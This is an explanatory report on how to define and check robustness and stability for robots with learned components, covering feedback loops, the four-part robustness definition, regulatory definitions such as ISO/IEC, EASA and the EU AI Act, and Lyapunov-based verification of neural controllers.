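# Robustness and Stability of Whole Robotic Systems with Learned Components: Definitions and How to Check Them

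## The robot as a feedback loop with learned parts

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and moves. In a robot with learned components, part of that computation is learned from data. For example, engineers fit a neural network to labelled images so that it can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, instead of writing the rules by hand. The network's test score is typically the share of correct answers on images that the engineers kept out of training. Whether the robot avoids pedestrians also depends on the camera, the brakes, the speed of the onboard computer, and what the rest of the software does with a wrong answer. A robot can therefore fail even though every part passed its own test, or succeed even though one part is often wrong. Definitions of "stable" and "robust" therefore need to cover the whole machine, and they rest on a few ideas from control engineering.

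### Two designs

Two imagined robots in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrate most of what this section covers. One is a drone that delivers parcels in a city. Its software is a chain of modules: perception uses sensor data to estimate where the drone is and what surrounds it, prediction estimates how other moving things will behave, planning chooses a route, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Self-driving cars have long used the same layout, with modules that pass each other quantities a person can read, such as boxes around detected objects and forecast paths several seconds long. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), this layout makes debugging easier and lets engineers replace one module without changing the others.

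Calling the robot's modules a "chain" simplifies their timing, because they run at different rates. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, describes a typical quadrotor that detects objects about 30 times a second, replans about 10 times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second, but updates its three-dimensional map only about twice a second. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels about 5 metres between map updates, so it can react too late even if every module processes its data correctly.

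The other robot is an arm that folds clothes and washes dishes in people's homes. Its tasks vary too much to divide neatly into modules, so a single network, the policy, takes in the robot's observations and outputs its motions. Engineers call this design end-to-end. Many current examples are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which also take a written instruction. Sinha and colleagues described the arm as a future system, but similar robots now exist. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, reported in September 2026 that its machines completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed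 9%. These scores measure whole robots, so they don't by themselves show which part caused the failures in the other 44% of trials.

Many robots fall between modular and end-to-end designs. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) arranges vision-based controllers by how much classical control structure they keep, and finds that modular designs still dominate in fast flight, driving and walking. Gammelli and colleagues see the field moving towards end-to-end systems, often with classical algorithms wrapped around the learned policy as a safety layer. Neither design is inherently safer. In a modular pipeline, a bad measurement early on can corrupt every later step. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (Huang and Gao, 2026) found a VLA policy competitive with a modular pipeline under perception disturbances that were absent from the policy's training.

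Modular and end-to-end robots can have the same inputs and outputs. *TiPToP* (2026), which describes a modular system for handling objects, compares it directly with end-to-end policies because both take camera images, joint angles and an instruction and return motions. A requirement such as "the cup ends up on the shelf" therefore applies to either design. The end-to-end robot has no intermediate point where an engineer could require, for example, that the position estimate be right to within a centimetre.

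### State, plant and loop

The state of a robot is the smallest set of quantities that, together with all later commands, fixes how it will move from now on. For a cart on a straight track the state is position and velocity. Position alone will not do, since a photograph of the cart does not settle where it will be a second later. Gammelli and colleagues write the general case as two equations,

dx/dt = f(x, u) and y = h(x, u),

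where x is the state, u the command and y what the sensors measure. The first equation gives the rate at which the state changes, the second what the robot can measure of it. How much to put into x is a choice. For a car in city traffic, position, heading and velocity may be enough; for a racing car the tyres and suspension matter too.

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which here is the physical robot together with its surroundings. *Control Theory Tutorial* separates intrinsic processes from designed ones by whether an engineer can adjust them. A learned component counts as designed, although its designers chose the data and the training method but did not write the behaviour.

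Software and plant form a closed loop when each acts on the other. Commands move the robot, the movement changes what the sensors measure, and the measurements change the next command. In an open loop, the commands are fixed in advance. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a grid towards a goal. Without wind, a fixed list of moves and a rule that assigns a move to every square produce the same path. When wind pushes the robot off that path, the fixed list leads it away from the goal, but the rule still brings it there because it assigns a move to whichever square the robot lands on.

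A robot often closes the loop around some quantities and leaves it open around others. TiPToP builds its picture of the scene from the first image, plans, and then follows the plan without checking the scene again. Its joint controller corrects errors in the arm's own motion, but if someone moves a cup after that first image, the robot does not detect the change. Many end-to-end policies output a batch of motions per image, so they can have the same gap for a shorter time. Huang and Gao's rover varies the length of the batch according to how far it can safely travel on one observation.

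The wind is a disturbance, which Verimag's lecture slides *Fundamentals of Dynamical Systems* define as something that modifies the inputs or outputs of a system. This definition covers both gusts and sensor noise. For robots with learned parts, the term must also include any departure from the conditions that the designers assumed, such as a dead motor, or nightfall if the engineers trained the drone's vision on daytime images.

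### Errors that come back

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter summary of a control textbook, explains that feedback can keep a system working as intended when its parameters change, but can also cause instability and carry sensor noise into the motion. Suppose a controller pulls a frictionless cart towards a target with a force proportional to the remaining distance. The cart is moving fastest when it reaches the target, so it overshoots and keeps swinging back and forth forever. It settles only if the controller adds a force that opposes the velocity. Pulling harder does not stop the swinging, and very strong corrections amplify measurement noise.

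The quality of a learned policy also depends on where the robot is. Behaviour cloning, the usual way to train a policy from demonstrations, fits a network to the actions an expert took in the situations the expert met. If the network makes a small mistake that leaves the gripper a centimetre to the left of any position in the demonstrations, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, the next action is a little worse, and the gripper drifts further. The robot has feedback throughout, but as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, feedback does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every situation the robot gets into.

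*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the drift can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Drift that grows by 10% a step turns one millimetre into about twelve centimetres in fifty steps. In such cases the problem comes from the loop that the plant forms with an imperfect copy of the expert. The proof doesn't show that such growth is usual, and the same paper finds that demonstrations with good coverage avoid it. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") is a standard way to get this coverage. Engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, add the answers to the training data and train again.

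This undermines the ordinary way of testing a network. A test score predicts later performance if the later inputs are independent draws from the same source as the test images, but a robot's inputs don't meet that condition. They are affected by the robot's own actions, and they also share causes. Sinha and colleagues observe that a car's perception network may train on shuffled images from all kinds of weather, whereas a single trip usually has one kind. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. The first misses at random, image by image. The second misses every pedestrian on the one trip in a hundred that is foggy, and none on the other trips. The chance that ten images in a row are all misses is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> for the first detector and 1 in 100 for the second. A car can probably brake in time after one missed image, but it may not after ten.

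Some misses matter more than others. The drone can safely overlook an unfamiliar bird in the distance but not a tree in front of it. In *System-Level Anomalies*, a lecture on robot safety, Bajcsy shows two wrong forecasts of human behaviour that are equally large by the usual measure of distance, but only one leads to a failure of the whole system. She distinguishes them by regret, which is how much better the robot could have done, with hindsight, than it did. A wrong forecast has zero regret if the best action would have been the same with a correct one.

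### Where the system ends

We have not yet defined "the whole robot." According to Verimag's slides, a system must be precisely identified, so that we know what belongs to it and what does not. A robot has at least three reasonable boundaries.

The narrowest boundary encloses only the software. Engineers test it by playing back recorded images and comparing the outputs with the right answers. A wider boundary adds the robot's body and immediate surroundings, which introduce new ways to fail. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable, or the motion late. A playback test would mark a target correct if it was right when the software computed it, even if it was wrong by the time the gripper arrived. The widest boundary adds the people and the site, including operators,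 passers-by, other robots and the mobile network.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much the choice matters. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests led to a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that stopped cars blocked traffic. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another, and suggested that such jams are hard to clear when each car is treated as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

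"The car can handle a dark signal" was therefore a fair description of thousands of individual crossings, but not of the fleet, its staff and the streets together. Waymo says the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. This time, as with the foggy detector, requests that normally arrive separately had one cause and came all at once.

A claim can also fail at a narrow boundary and hold at a wider one, as when the drone's detector misses the distant bird but the drone still flies on safely. Moving the boundary also changes what counts as a disturbance. A slow reply from the staff is an outside disturbance when the system is a single car, but once the system includes the staff, the delay is part of its own behaviour and the designers are responsible for it.

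### A robot approaching a target

A very small robot is enough to make these ideas exact. It moves along a line and should stop at a target. Its distance from the target is x centimetres, positive while it is short of the target and negative once it has passed. A learned estimator computes the distance from a camera image and reports x + e, where e is its error. In each step the robot moves by a fraction k of the reported distance and halts. Hence

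next x = x − k(x + e).

The robot halts after every step, so the state is x alone and need not include velocity. The plant is the robot on its track, the learned component is the estimator, and e is the disturbance. A requirement on the whole robot would concern x, whereas a test of the software alone would measure e.

Suppose the robot starts 20 cm from its target, with k = 0.5 and an estimator that always overestimates the distance by 2 cm. In the first step the estimate is 22 cm, so the robot moves 11 cm and 9 cm remain. In the second the estimate is 11 cm, so the robot moves 5.5 cm and 3.5 cm remain. With a perfect estimator, the remaining distances would have been 10 cm and then 5 cm, so after two steps the robot with the faulty estimator is closer to its target. It loses this advantage later, because at the target, where x = 0, the estimate would still be 2 cm and the robot would drive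 1 cm past.

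## What the words "stable" and "robust" claim

If the robot with the faulty estimator keeps running, it comes to rest 2 cm past its target, because the estimator outputs 0 when the true distance is −2 cm. If someone pushes the robot away, it returns to the same spot, so an engineer could fairly call it stable. Whether it is robust to the estimator's error depends on whether 2 cm matters, which nobody has decided yet. People often use the two words as near synonyms, even in some technical documents, but evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other.

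### Staying, withstanding and returning

Philosophers who compared how the natural and social sciences use "stability" found three meanings. Constancy is the absence of change. Robustness is little or no change when something disturbs the system. Resilience is the return to an earlier state after a disturbance. Robustness is then the limiting case of resilience, in which the system never leaves its state and so has nothing to recover from. Constancy is separate from both. A robot can stand still for a year because nobody touches it and then topple at the first push, while a patrol robot that is always moving may return to its route after every detour. In control theory, stability means staying near a desired state or returning to it, so it covers both robustness and resilience.

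Erica Jen of the Santa Fe Institute drew the line between "stable" and "robust" differently. She argued in 2003 that robustness concerns the persistence of some feature of a system under perturbations that differ in kind from those of stability theory and often come several at once. A basic stability analysis takes the equations of motion as given and checks whether the state returns after a small displacement. This covers a gust that pushes a six-rotor drone half a metre sideways, because the gust changes the state x in the equation dx/dt = f(x, u), whereas a rotor failure changes f itself. After a rotor failure, the drone may still deliver its parcel by shifting thrust to the other five rotors, flying more slowly, or landing and calling for a van. The delivery then persists although almost everything else about the flight has changed. Jen therefore includes in the study of robustness a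 system's organisation, its implicit assumptions about its environment and its ability to switch between functions.

Control engineers might object that they have long analysed plants with uncertain or changing parameters. If they can write the rotor failure into the equations, they can analyse stability again. This blurs Jen's boundary between kinds of perturbation, but her other point still holds. A robust system keeps a feature that somebody cares about, which need not be a state that the system stays near. The delivery can therefore be robust when the flight path is not stable. A system can also be stable without being robust. The robot on its track returns after a push of any size, but if its camera freezes on an image taken 5 cm from the target, the robot advances 2.5 cm in every step and never stops.

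### Four blanks to fill

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness in machine learning as a relation with four places. The robustness target is what should stay the same. The modifier is what changes, the domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is how much deviation is acceptable. In symbols, T is robust to M over the domain D with tolerance α if

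d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between T as it normally is and T after the change. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets M to m, rather than waiting for that value to occur. For example, a warehouse robot may have fewer recorded collisions in the dark because operators drive it slowly at night, even though darkness makes it worse at detecting obstacles. Switching off the lights and changing nothing else would show the effect of darkness. The claim can be true even if nobody makes the change, so a drone can be robust to a rotor failure that never happens.

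Jen's word "feature" is a clearer name for T than "target", because the robot on the track already has a target in the ordinary sense. A complete claim about this robot, with k = 0.5, could read as follows.

- Feature: the robot's distance from its target.
- Modifier: the estimator's error e.
- Domain: every sequence of errors between −2 and 2 cm, for any start within 20 cm of the target.
- Tolerance: 3 cm, from the fifth step onwards.

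Arithmetic proves it. Each step halves the true distance, and the error then shifts the robot by at most 1 cm. From 20 cm, the distance after each of the first five steps is therefore at most 11, 6.5, 4.25, 3.125 and 2.5625 cm. A robot within 3 cm is within 2.5 cm one step later, so it never leaves the permitted zone. The claim would be false with a tolerance of 2.5 cm, because a robot that starts 20 cm short with an estimator that always reports 2 cm too little is still 2.5625 cm away after five steps.

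If any of the four blanks is empty, no run can settle whether the claim is true, because someone can fill the blank after the test to suit the result. Without the feature, "robust to errors of up to 2 cm" is both true and false of the same robot. If the error alternates between 2 and −2 cm, the robot can end up moving back and forth by 1.33 cm forever, so it stays within 3 cm of its target but never comes to rest. Without the modifier, the claim covers dead motors and frozen cameras, which nobody has examined. Without the domain, a critic can always choose an error of 50 cm, and the manufacturer can always reply that such errors don't count. Without the tolerance, two people can watch the robot stop 2 cm from its target and disagree about whether it passed.

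Freiesleben and Grote also separate testing robustness from improving it. Engineers test a model by keeping it fixed and varying the conditions, and they improve it by changing how they build it, for example by adding altered images to the training data. A supplier who says that a vision system is robust because it trained on noisy images has described a method of improvement without filling in any of the four blanks.

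Feedback makes it harder to choose a modifier. Freiesleben and Grote describe a pipeline that runs from data collection through training to use, in which a modifier must come before whatever it affects. The modifier they discuss most is the distribution of inputs in use, which on a robot depends partly on the robot's own actions. They consider models that change their own inputs, such as a hospital's triage model that leads some patients to avoid the hospital, but a robot changes its inputs at every step. A cleaner choice is something the loop does not control, such as the lighting or a dead motor, with the images changing as a result. The claim about the track robot avoids the problem in a different way, because it covers every sequence of errors up to 2 cm, including those that depend on where the robot is.

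Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask two questions in *Lost in Vagueness*: robustness of what, and robustness to what? Their examples show that the answer to the first must be more specific than "performance". A video filter for children should let very few harmful clips through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shoplifting detector may raise false alarms if it catches most thieves. A car's pedestrian detector involves the same kind of trade-off, between missing people and braking needlessly, and a disturbance can make one of these errors more common without affecting the other.

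Tamponi and colleagues consider robustness to changes in a model's input, which is too narrow for a whole robot. A dead motor or a worn tyre may leave the camera image unchanged but still alter the effect of a correct command. Freiesleben and Grote's modifier covers such cases because it can be anything that causally affects the feature.

### Official definitions

Three official texts define or regulate these properties for learned components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is a draft on statistical testing from two international standards bodies. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers software that assists a human or works in a team with one. The third is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives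 in full. These texts fill the four blanks to very different degrees.

| Term and text | What should persist | Under what change | Size of change | Permitted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, ISO/IEC draft | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Unlimited | Not stated |
| Stability, ISO/IEC draft | The output | Specified perturbations of the input | To be specified | None |
| Stability of the model, EASA | The output | Small perturbations of the input | Less than δ | Less than ε |
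| Stability of the learning algorithm, EASA | The trained model | Perturbations of the training data | Not stated | Not "a lot" |
| Robustness, AI Act | An "appropriate" level, held consistently | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment | Not stated | Not stated |

No machine could meet the ISO/IEC definition of robustness if the phrase "under any circumstances" were taken literally. Every drone, for example, has a wind speed at which it stops delivering parcels. The draft treats the phrase as a general goal, however, and its detailed rules are much stricter about what an organisation must specify. The organisation has to document the intended domain of use, decide whether it is testing unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it, and set a threshold before the assessment. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise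 is an unusual condition inside the domain, and Austrian German lies outside it. Quoting only the definition leaves out the requirements that make a robustness claim checkable.

The draft defines stability as invariant output under specified perturbations, which causes a different problem for robots. To hover in one place, a drone must tilt into a gust and speed up some of its propellers. A controller with invariant output would send the same commands in wind as in still air, and the drone would drift away. The fixed list of moves that led the robot off course on the windy grid also had invariant output. In a feedback loop, the required result, such as the drone's position, should stay nearly constant, and the commands have to vary to keep it that way.

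The output of some components should be invariant under some changes. The estimator on the track should report 20 cm at both noon and dusk if the true distance is 20 cm both times. If someone moves the target 10 cm further away, the estimate must rise by 10 cm. Dusk may alter every pixel in the image and the moved target only a few, so a tester has to know what changed in the world, not just how much the image changed, to tell which response is right. An invariant estimate also doesn't imply an invariant command. A car whose cameras have a shorter range at dusk should probably slow down, although the road has not changed.

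The ISO/IEC draft allows for this. It considers whether a system should keep its output unchanged or respond to the change within a limit, and it includes properties other than stability. Sensitivity lets the output vary within a certain neighbourhood. Reachability applies when the network controls an agent in an environment, and the tester checks whether the agent can get into a named set of states, such as positions inside a wall. According to the draft, ordinary stability tests treat each input as independent, whereas a reachability test uses a coherent sequence of inputs. Reachability comes closest to a claim about a whole robot. The draft also states that random sampling can miss the sequences that lead to the bad states, and it restricts statistical tests of this kind to networks with a small enough output space.

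EASA's two senses of "stability" concern different objects. Stability of the learning algorithm means that small changes to the training data don't change the resulting model much. It matters to an operator who retrains a fleet's vision system every month and does not want the aircraft to behave differently because a few hundred images went missing. It is a property of a training procedure, and a single robot can't have it. Stability of the model is a property of one trained network f. For inputs z and z′ from the permitted set,

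if ‖z′ − z‖ < δ, then ‖f(z′) − f(z)‖ < ε.

Unlike the ISO/IEC definition, this one allows the output to change by less than ε. That limit can still be wrong for a controller. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a tree and must turn at least 5 degrees left or right to avoid it. Its policy turns left when the tree is slightly right of centre, and right when the tree is slightly left of centre. As the tree shifts across the centre of the image, the command has to jump by at least 10 degrees. If ε is below 10 degrees, no δ is small enough for the policy to satisfy the condition there. A policy whose output changed smoothly would steer the drone into the tree for some positions of the tree near the centre.

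A useless component can also easily satisfy the condition. An estimator that reports 7 cm for every image satisfies it for any δ and ε, because the formula compares outputs only with each other, not with the true values. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA lists robustness testing as only one part of the evidence that a system performs its intended function within a declared operational domain. The declaration specifies the domain of the robustness claim, and the intended function indicates the feature.

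Article 15 of the AI Act is broader than either of these documents in one useful respect. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its operating environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It also allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A robot that stops safely when its vision fails could therefore count as robust even though the vision component is not. The article also uses the term "feedback loops" for cases where a system that keeps learning during use produces biased outputs that may influence its later inputs, which is different from the term's meaning in control engineering.

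None of this is precise enough to test. The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without specifying one, and tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

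The same amending regulation moved machinery, which includes most industrial robots, to a part of the Act under which Article 15 does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation is also handled separately, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

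### Two robots that pass the wrong tests

Robustness is easily confused with reliability, safety and resilience. Reliability is the chance that a robot does its job for a stated time under the conditions it usually meets. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. Resilience, as above, is recovery after a disturbance. The ISO/IEC draft notes that a related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, classes robustness as a part of reliability. Robustness and reliability overlap, but an average over usual conditions can hide a total failure under one of those conditions. For example, the detector that misses every pedestrian in fog works on 99 trips in 100. Moving the car to a city without fog makes the detector more reliable but no more robust. A gripper that drops one cup in ten in both bright and dim light is robust to lighting but unreliable.

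A robot that never moves is a harder case. If k = 0 on the track, the next x always equals x, so the estimator's error has no effect. The robot's distance from its target is then robust to errors of any size under Freiesleben and Grote's formula, with a tolerance of zero, because nothing in the domain changes it. The robot also passes the weakest test of control theory, Lyapunov stability, which in essence requires only that small displacements stay small. It stays 1 cm from the target if it starts there, but it also stays 20 cm away if it starts there, and then it never does its job.

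A robot's ability to stop at any time is an argument for its safety only if stopping is safe for that robot in that place. A robot that stops in an empty hall harms nobody, but one that stops on a road may be an obstacle, as Waymo's cars were during the San Francisco power cut. Unlike a wheeled cart, a humanoid robot falls over when the power to its legs is cut. This hazard is relevant to ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance actively.

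In the other hard case, the track robot moves a great deal but settles in the wrong place. With k = 0.5 and an estimator that always reads 10 cm too high, it settles 10 cm past its target. If it is pushed to a point 6 cm short of the target, its next positions are 2, 6, 8 and 9 cm past the target, so its distance from its resting place halves with every step. It is stable and resilient, and dependable in the everyday sense, since it always ends up in the same place. By the formula it is also robust to pushes, because its final position is the same with or without a push.

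Both robots pass because the formula compares disturbed behaviour with normal behaviour, and their normal behaviour is already a failure. Freiesleben and Grote answer this by saying that robustness presupposes a model that works under its training conditions. The ISO/IEC draft likewise describes robustness as building on existing performance, but its pass mark for one common test depends only on how far performance drops. If the permitted drop is 10 percentage points, a robot fails if it succeeds in 95% of trials in good light and 80% in dim light, but passes if it succeeds in 5% of trials in either light.

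The repair is to measure from what the requirement demands. If T* is the required value of the feature, the condition becomes

d(T*, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The complete claim about the track robot already had this form, with a required distance of 0 and a tolerance of 3 cm. The motionless robot now fails from any start more than 3 cm away, and the robot with the 10 cm bias fails wherever it starts. Whether a 10 cm error counts as a failure depends on the requirement, and it might be acceptable on a charging pad half a metre wide.

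This version does not detect a disturbance that increases the robot's final distance from 0.1 cm to 2.9 cm, although that uses up nearly all of the margin. Engineers looking for the source of a problem will often want the comparison with normal behaviour, while people who work beside the robot need the comparison with the requirement. The requirement must also include completing the task, because a motionless robot in an empty hall would satisfy a requirement that only rules out collisions.

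The difference between robustness and resilience matters most for requirements that a robot can't meet again once it has violated them. A drone that a gust pushes off its route can return to it, and a few seconds' deviation may do no harm. But a car that has hit someone can't satisfy "no collision" by driving well for the rest of the trip, so a good record of recovery can't replace robustness for this kind of requirement. Article 15 uses "resilient" for both withstanding faults and coping with them, so it doesn't specify which of the two a manufacturer has to show.

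### One definition or many

A general definition of robustness is useful only if the things it covers have something in common. Freiesleben and Grote reject the idea that "robustness" is just a label for unrelated problems, and they support this with four failures that different research communities study under different names. A model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using confounding clues, such as hooks at the edge of the image. A model that detected eye disease as well as specialists during development could not grade many photographs from clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A coloured patch in the scene disrupted the system that self-driving cars use to measure motion. A credit model was fair until the more privileged applicants learned to game it. In each case performance depended on a condition that changed in use, and the definition's four blanks can be filled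 in. Freiesleben and Grote also deny that generalisation, meaning success on new data of the same kind, could replace robustness, because robustness concerns data of a different kind.

This argument is stronger for robots. A delivery drone can encounter fog, a failed rotor and a relocated landing pad on the same flight. If the vision, control and planning teams each use their own definition, none of them can state what should hold when all three happen together. The ISO/IEC draft requires tests of both single perturbations and meaningful combinations, which assumes a common way to describe them.

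Tamponi and colleagues make the opposing case, against a general definition of robustness. They start from the intuitive idea that a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, then ask what counts as small, which output matters and how stable it has to be. Each answer narrows the definition, until it fits only one kind of system in one kind of place. They add that a system can be robust in one context and not in another, so robustness is not a fixed property of the system. An engineer could not learn from a general definition that 3 cm is acceptable at a charging pad but not in an operating theatre. A broad definition may even do harm if a supplier cites it without specifying the size of the input changes, the relevant output and how stable that output must be.

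The two positions differ less than they seem to. Freiesleben and Grote leave the domain and the tolerance open because those depend on the application. Tamponi and colleagues want to keep shared terms and principles, and to add standards for each field that name the relevant disturbances and the tests for them. Someone therefore still has to supply these details before a general definition can be applied to a particular robot, and it is misleading to treat the definition alone as a finding about that robot.

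So far, it is mostly the manufacturer who chooses the domain and the tolerance, and a manufacturer can choose values that the robot already meets. The EU asked its standards bodies in 2023 for detailed standards for high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, and by October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, on quality management. The ISO/IEC draft contains a partial safeguard that a buyer could adopt today, which is to fix the threshold and justify it in writing before anyone runs the test.

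## Stability of a closed loop that contains a neural network

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave stability its standard definitions in 1892. They describe how the robot moves, regardless of how its software was developed, so they apply to any closed loop, including one that contains a neural network. However, a neural network makes it much harder to check whether the loop meets them.

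### Definitions for a robot that comes to rest

Let x be the state of the whole closed loop and next x = F(x), where F combines the software and the plant. An equilibrium is a state in which the robot stays if nothing disturbs it. We measure x from the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is x = 0 and F(0) = 0. Let x(t) be the state after t steps and ‖x‖ the distance of x from the equilibrium. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define a weaker and a stronger kind of stability, and control engineers add a term for how far from the equilibrium the stronger kind extends.

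- Lyapunov stability: for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that, if ‖x(0)‖ < δ, then ‖x(t)‖ < ε at all later times. The robot stays as close as anyone demands, provided it starts close enough.
- Asymptotic stability: the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, and every start within some fixed distance of it leads to x(t) → 0.
- Region of attraction: the set of all starting states from which x(t) → 0.

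Without estimator error, the robot on its track moves from x to (1 − k)x in each step. With k = 0.5, it halves its distance to the target in every step, so it approaches the target from any start. With k = 2, a robot that starts 20 cm short of the target jumps to 20 cm past it and back again forever, so the target is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. With k = 2.5, an offset of 1 cm becomes 1.5 cm on the other side, then 2.25 cm on the original side, and keeps growing, so the target is not stable in either sense.

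The region of attraction matters most for learned components. Suppose the camera recognises the target only from 30 cm or less, and the estimator outputs 0 from further away. With k = 0.5 the target is still asymptotically stable, but a robot that starts 40 cm away never moves. Asymptotic stability guarantees only that the robot returns to the target if it starts within some distance of it, and that distance could be a millimetre.

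### A quantity that falls at every step

Lyapunov's method checks single steps, because nobody can follow the robot from every starting state forever. It requires a function V that assigns a number to every state, with V(0) = 0 and, for every x other than 0, V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x). The usual analogy is a marble in a bowl, which loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. V need not be physical energy, as long as it falls at every step.

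For the track robot, V = x² works:

V(F(x)) − V(x) = (1 − k)²x² − x² = −k(2 − k)x².

The change in V is negative for every x other than 0 exactly when k lies between 0 and 2. Because this holds for every such x, it covers every start and every later step. With k = 0.5 and a start 20 cm away, V falls from 400 to 100 to 25. With k = 1.5, the robot overshoots at every step, moving from 20 cm to −10 to 5, but V takes the same values.

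Such a proof doesn't show that the equilibrium is in the right place. For the robot whose estimator always reads 2 cm too high, x² can't be used in the proof, because it rises from 0 to 1 when the robot leaves the target. (x + 2)² falls at every step, which proves that the robot converges to x = −2 instead of the target.

For most nonlinear robots there is no general method for finding V, and a failed search doesn't show that the robot is unstable. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses a known two-variable example in which every path leads to the equilibrium, but no polynomial can serve as V for the whole plane. Researchers therefore often use a second neural network as V, since it can take shapes that a simple formula cannot.

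### Propose, search, retrain, prove

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller network and the network for V together. One of their test systems is a pendulum that a motor balances upright, and its state consists of angle and angular velocity. The controller network has 177 trainable parameters, and the networks for V have between 321 and 342.

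Training from random initial weights often fails, because a random controller may make the loop unstable, in which case no valid V exists. The controller is therefore first trained to imitate a standard linear controller. V is then trained for that controller, and finally both are trained together. The training penalises every sampled state at which V does not fall by a set margin. Meanwhile, a search program starts from random states, moves towards those where V rises most, and adds any violations it finds to the training data.

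When the penalty reaches zero, V falls at all the sampled states, but it may still rise between them. A verifier therefore divides the region into boxes and calculates an upper bound on V(F(x)) − V(x) for each box. If the bound is below zero, V falls everywhere in the box. If not, V may rise somewhere in the box, or the bound may be too loose, and the networks go back to training. Some network designs guarantee that V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so the verifier only has to check that V falls. The best of these designs passed verification in the first round in all five pendulum runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

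Even a complete check of a region doesn't prove that the robot converges from every point in it. Suppose the state is two numbers, p and q, that V = p² + 100q², and that every step from a point in the square where both lie between −1 and 1 lowers V. A step from p = 0, q = 1 to p = 5, q = 0 lowers V from 100 to 25 but takes the robot out of the square, where V hasn't been checked. The robot is certain to converge only from starts with V below 1, which fill about 8% of the square. V is at least 1 everywhere outside the square and falls at every step inside it, so a robot that starts with V below 1 can't leave.

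In practice, too, the certified region can be much smaller than the region checked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified that V decreases over a square that extends 12 units each way in angle and angular velocity, an area of 576. The certified part of the region of attraction had an average area of 132 for their best design and 40 for the ordinary network. They then raised the best design's average to 821 by checking rings around the square, without retraining.

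It is also hard to prove that V falls close to the equilibrium, because the change there is so small that rounding errors and loose limits hide it. With k = 0.5, the track robot's V falls by 0.75 when x is 1 cm, but by less than a millionth when x is a hundredth of a millimetre. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and state that they have therefore not proved asymptotic stability. This rarely matters for a robot that only has to stop within a millimetre. Where it does matter, engineers can check the neighbourhood separately, because a smooth loop is almost linear near its equilibrium and linear loops have an exact test. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines such a test with a solver's proof for the surrounding region, for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height.

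### How large a robot a proof can cover

In 2026, the *Hyperlyve* tool proved that V falls for a two-joint arm with a neural controller that has four layers of 64 neurons. The system has four dimensions, an angle and a velocity for each joint. The proof covers a region in which each angle is within 22.5 degrees of the target posture and each joint moves at no more than 22.5 degrees per second. Training V and completing the proof took about 53 minutes on average.

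The tool is fast because V's network divides the box into about 3,000 pieces, and V is linear on each one. If V is positive at the corners of a piece, it is positive throughout that piece. Its slope there is also constant, so the tool only has to bound the arm's equations of motion. An early candidate for V had 545 counterexamples, and a late one had a single counterexample, which the tool found in 13 seconds. A leading general-purpose verifier took 53 minutes to find one in the same late candidate, and another found none within an hour. Random tests could easily have missed it too.

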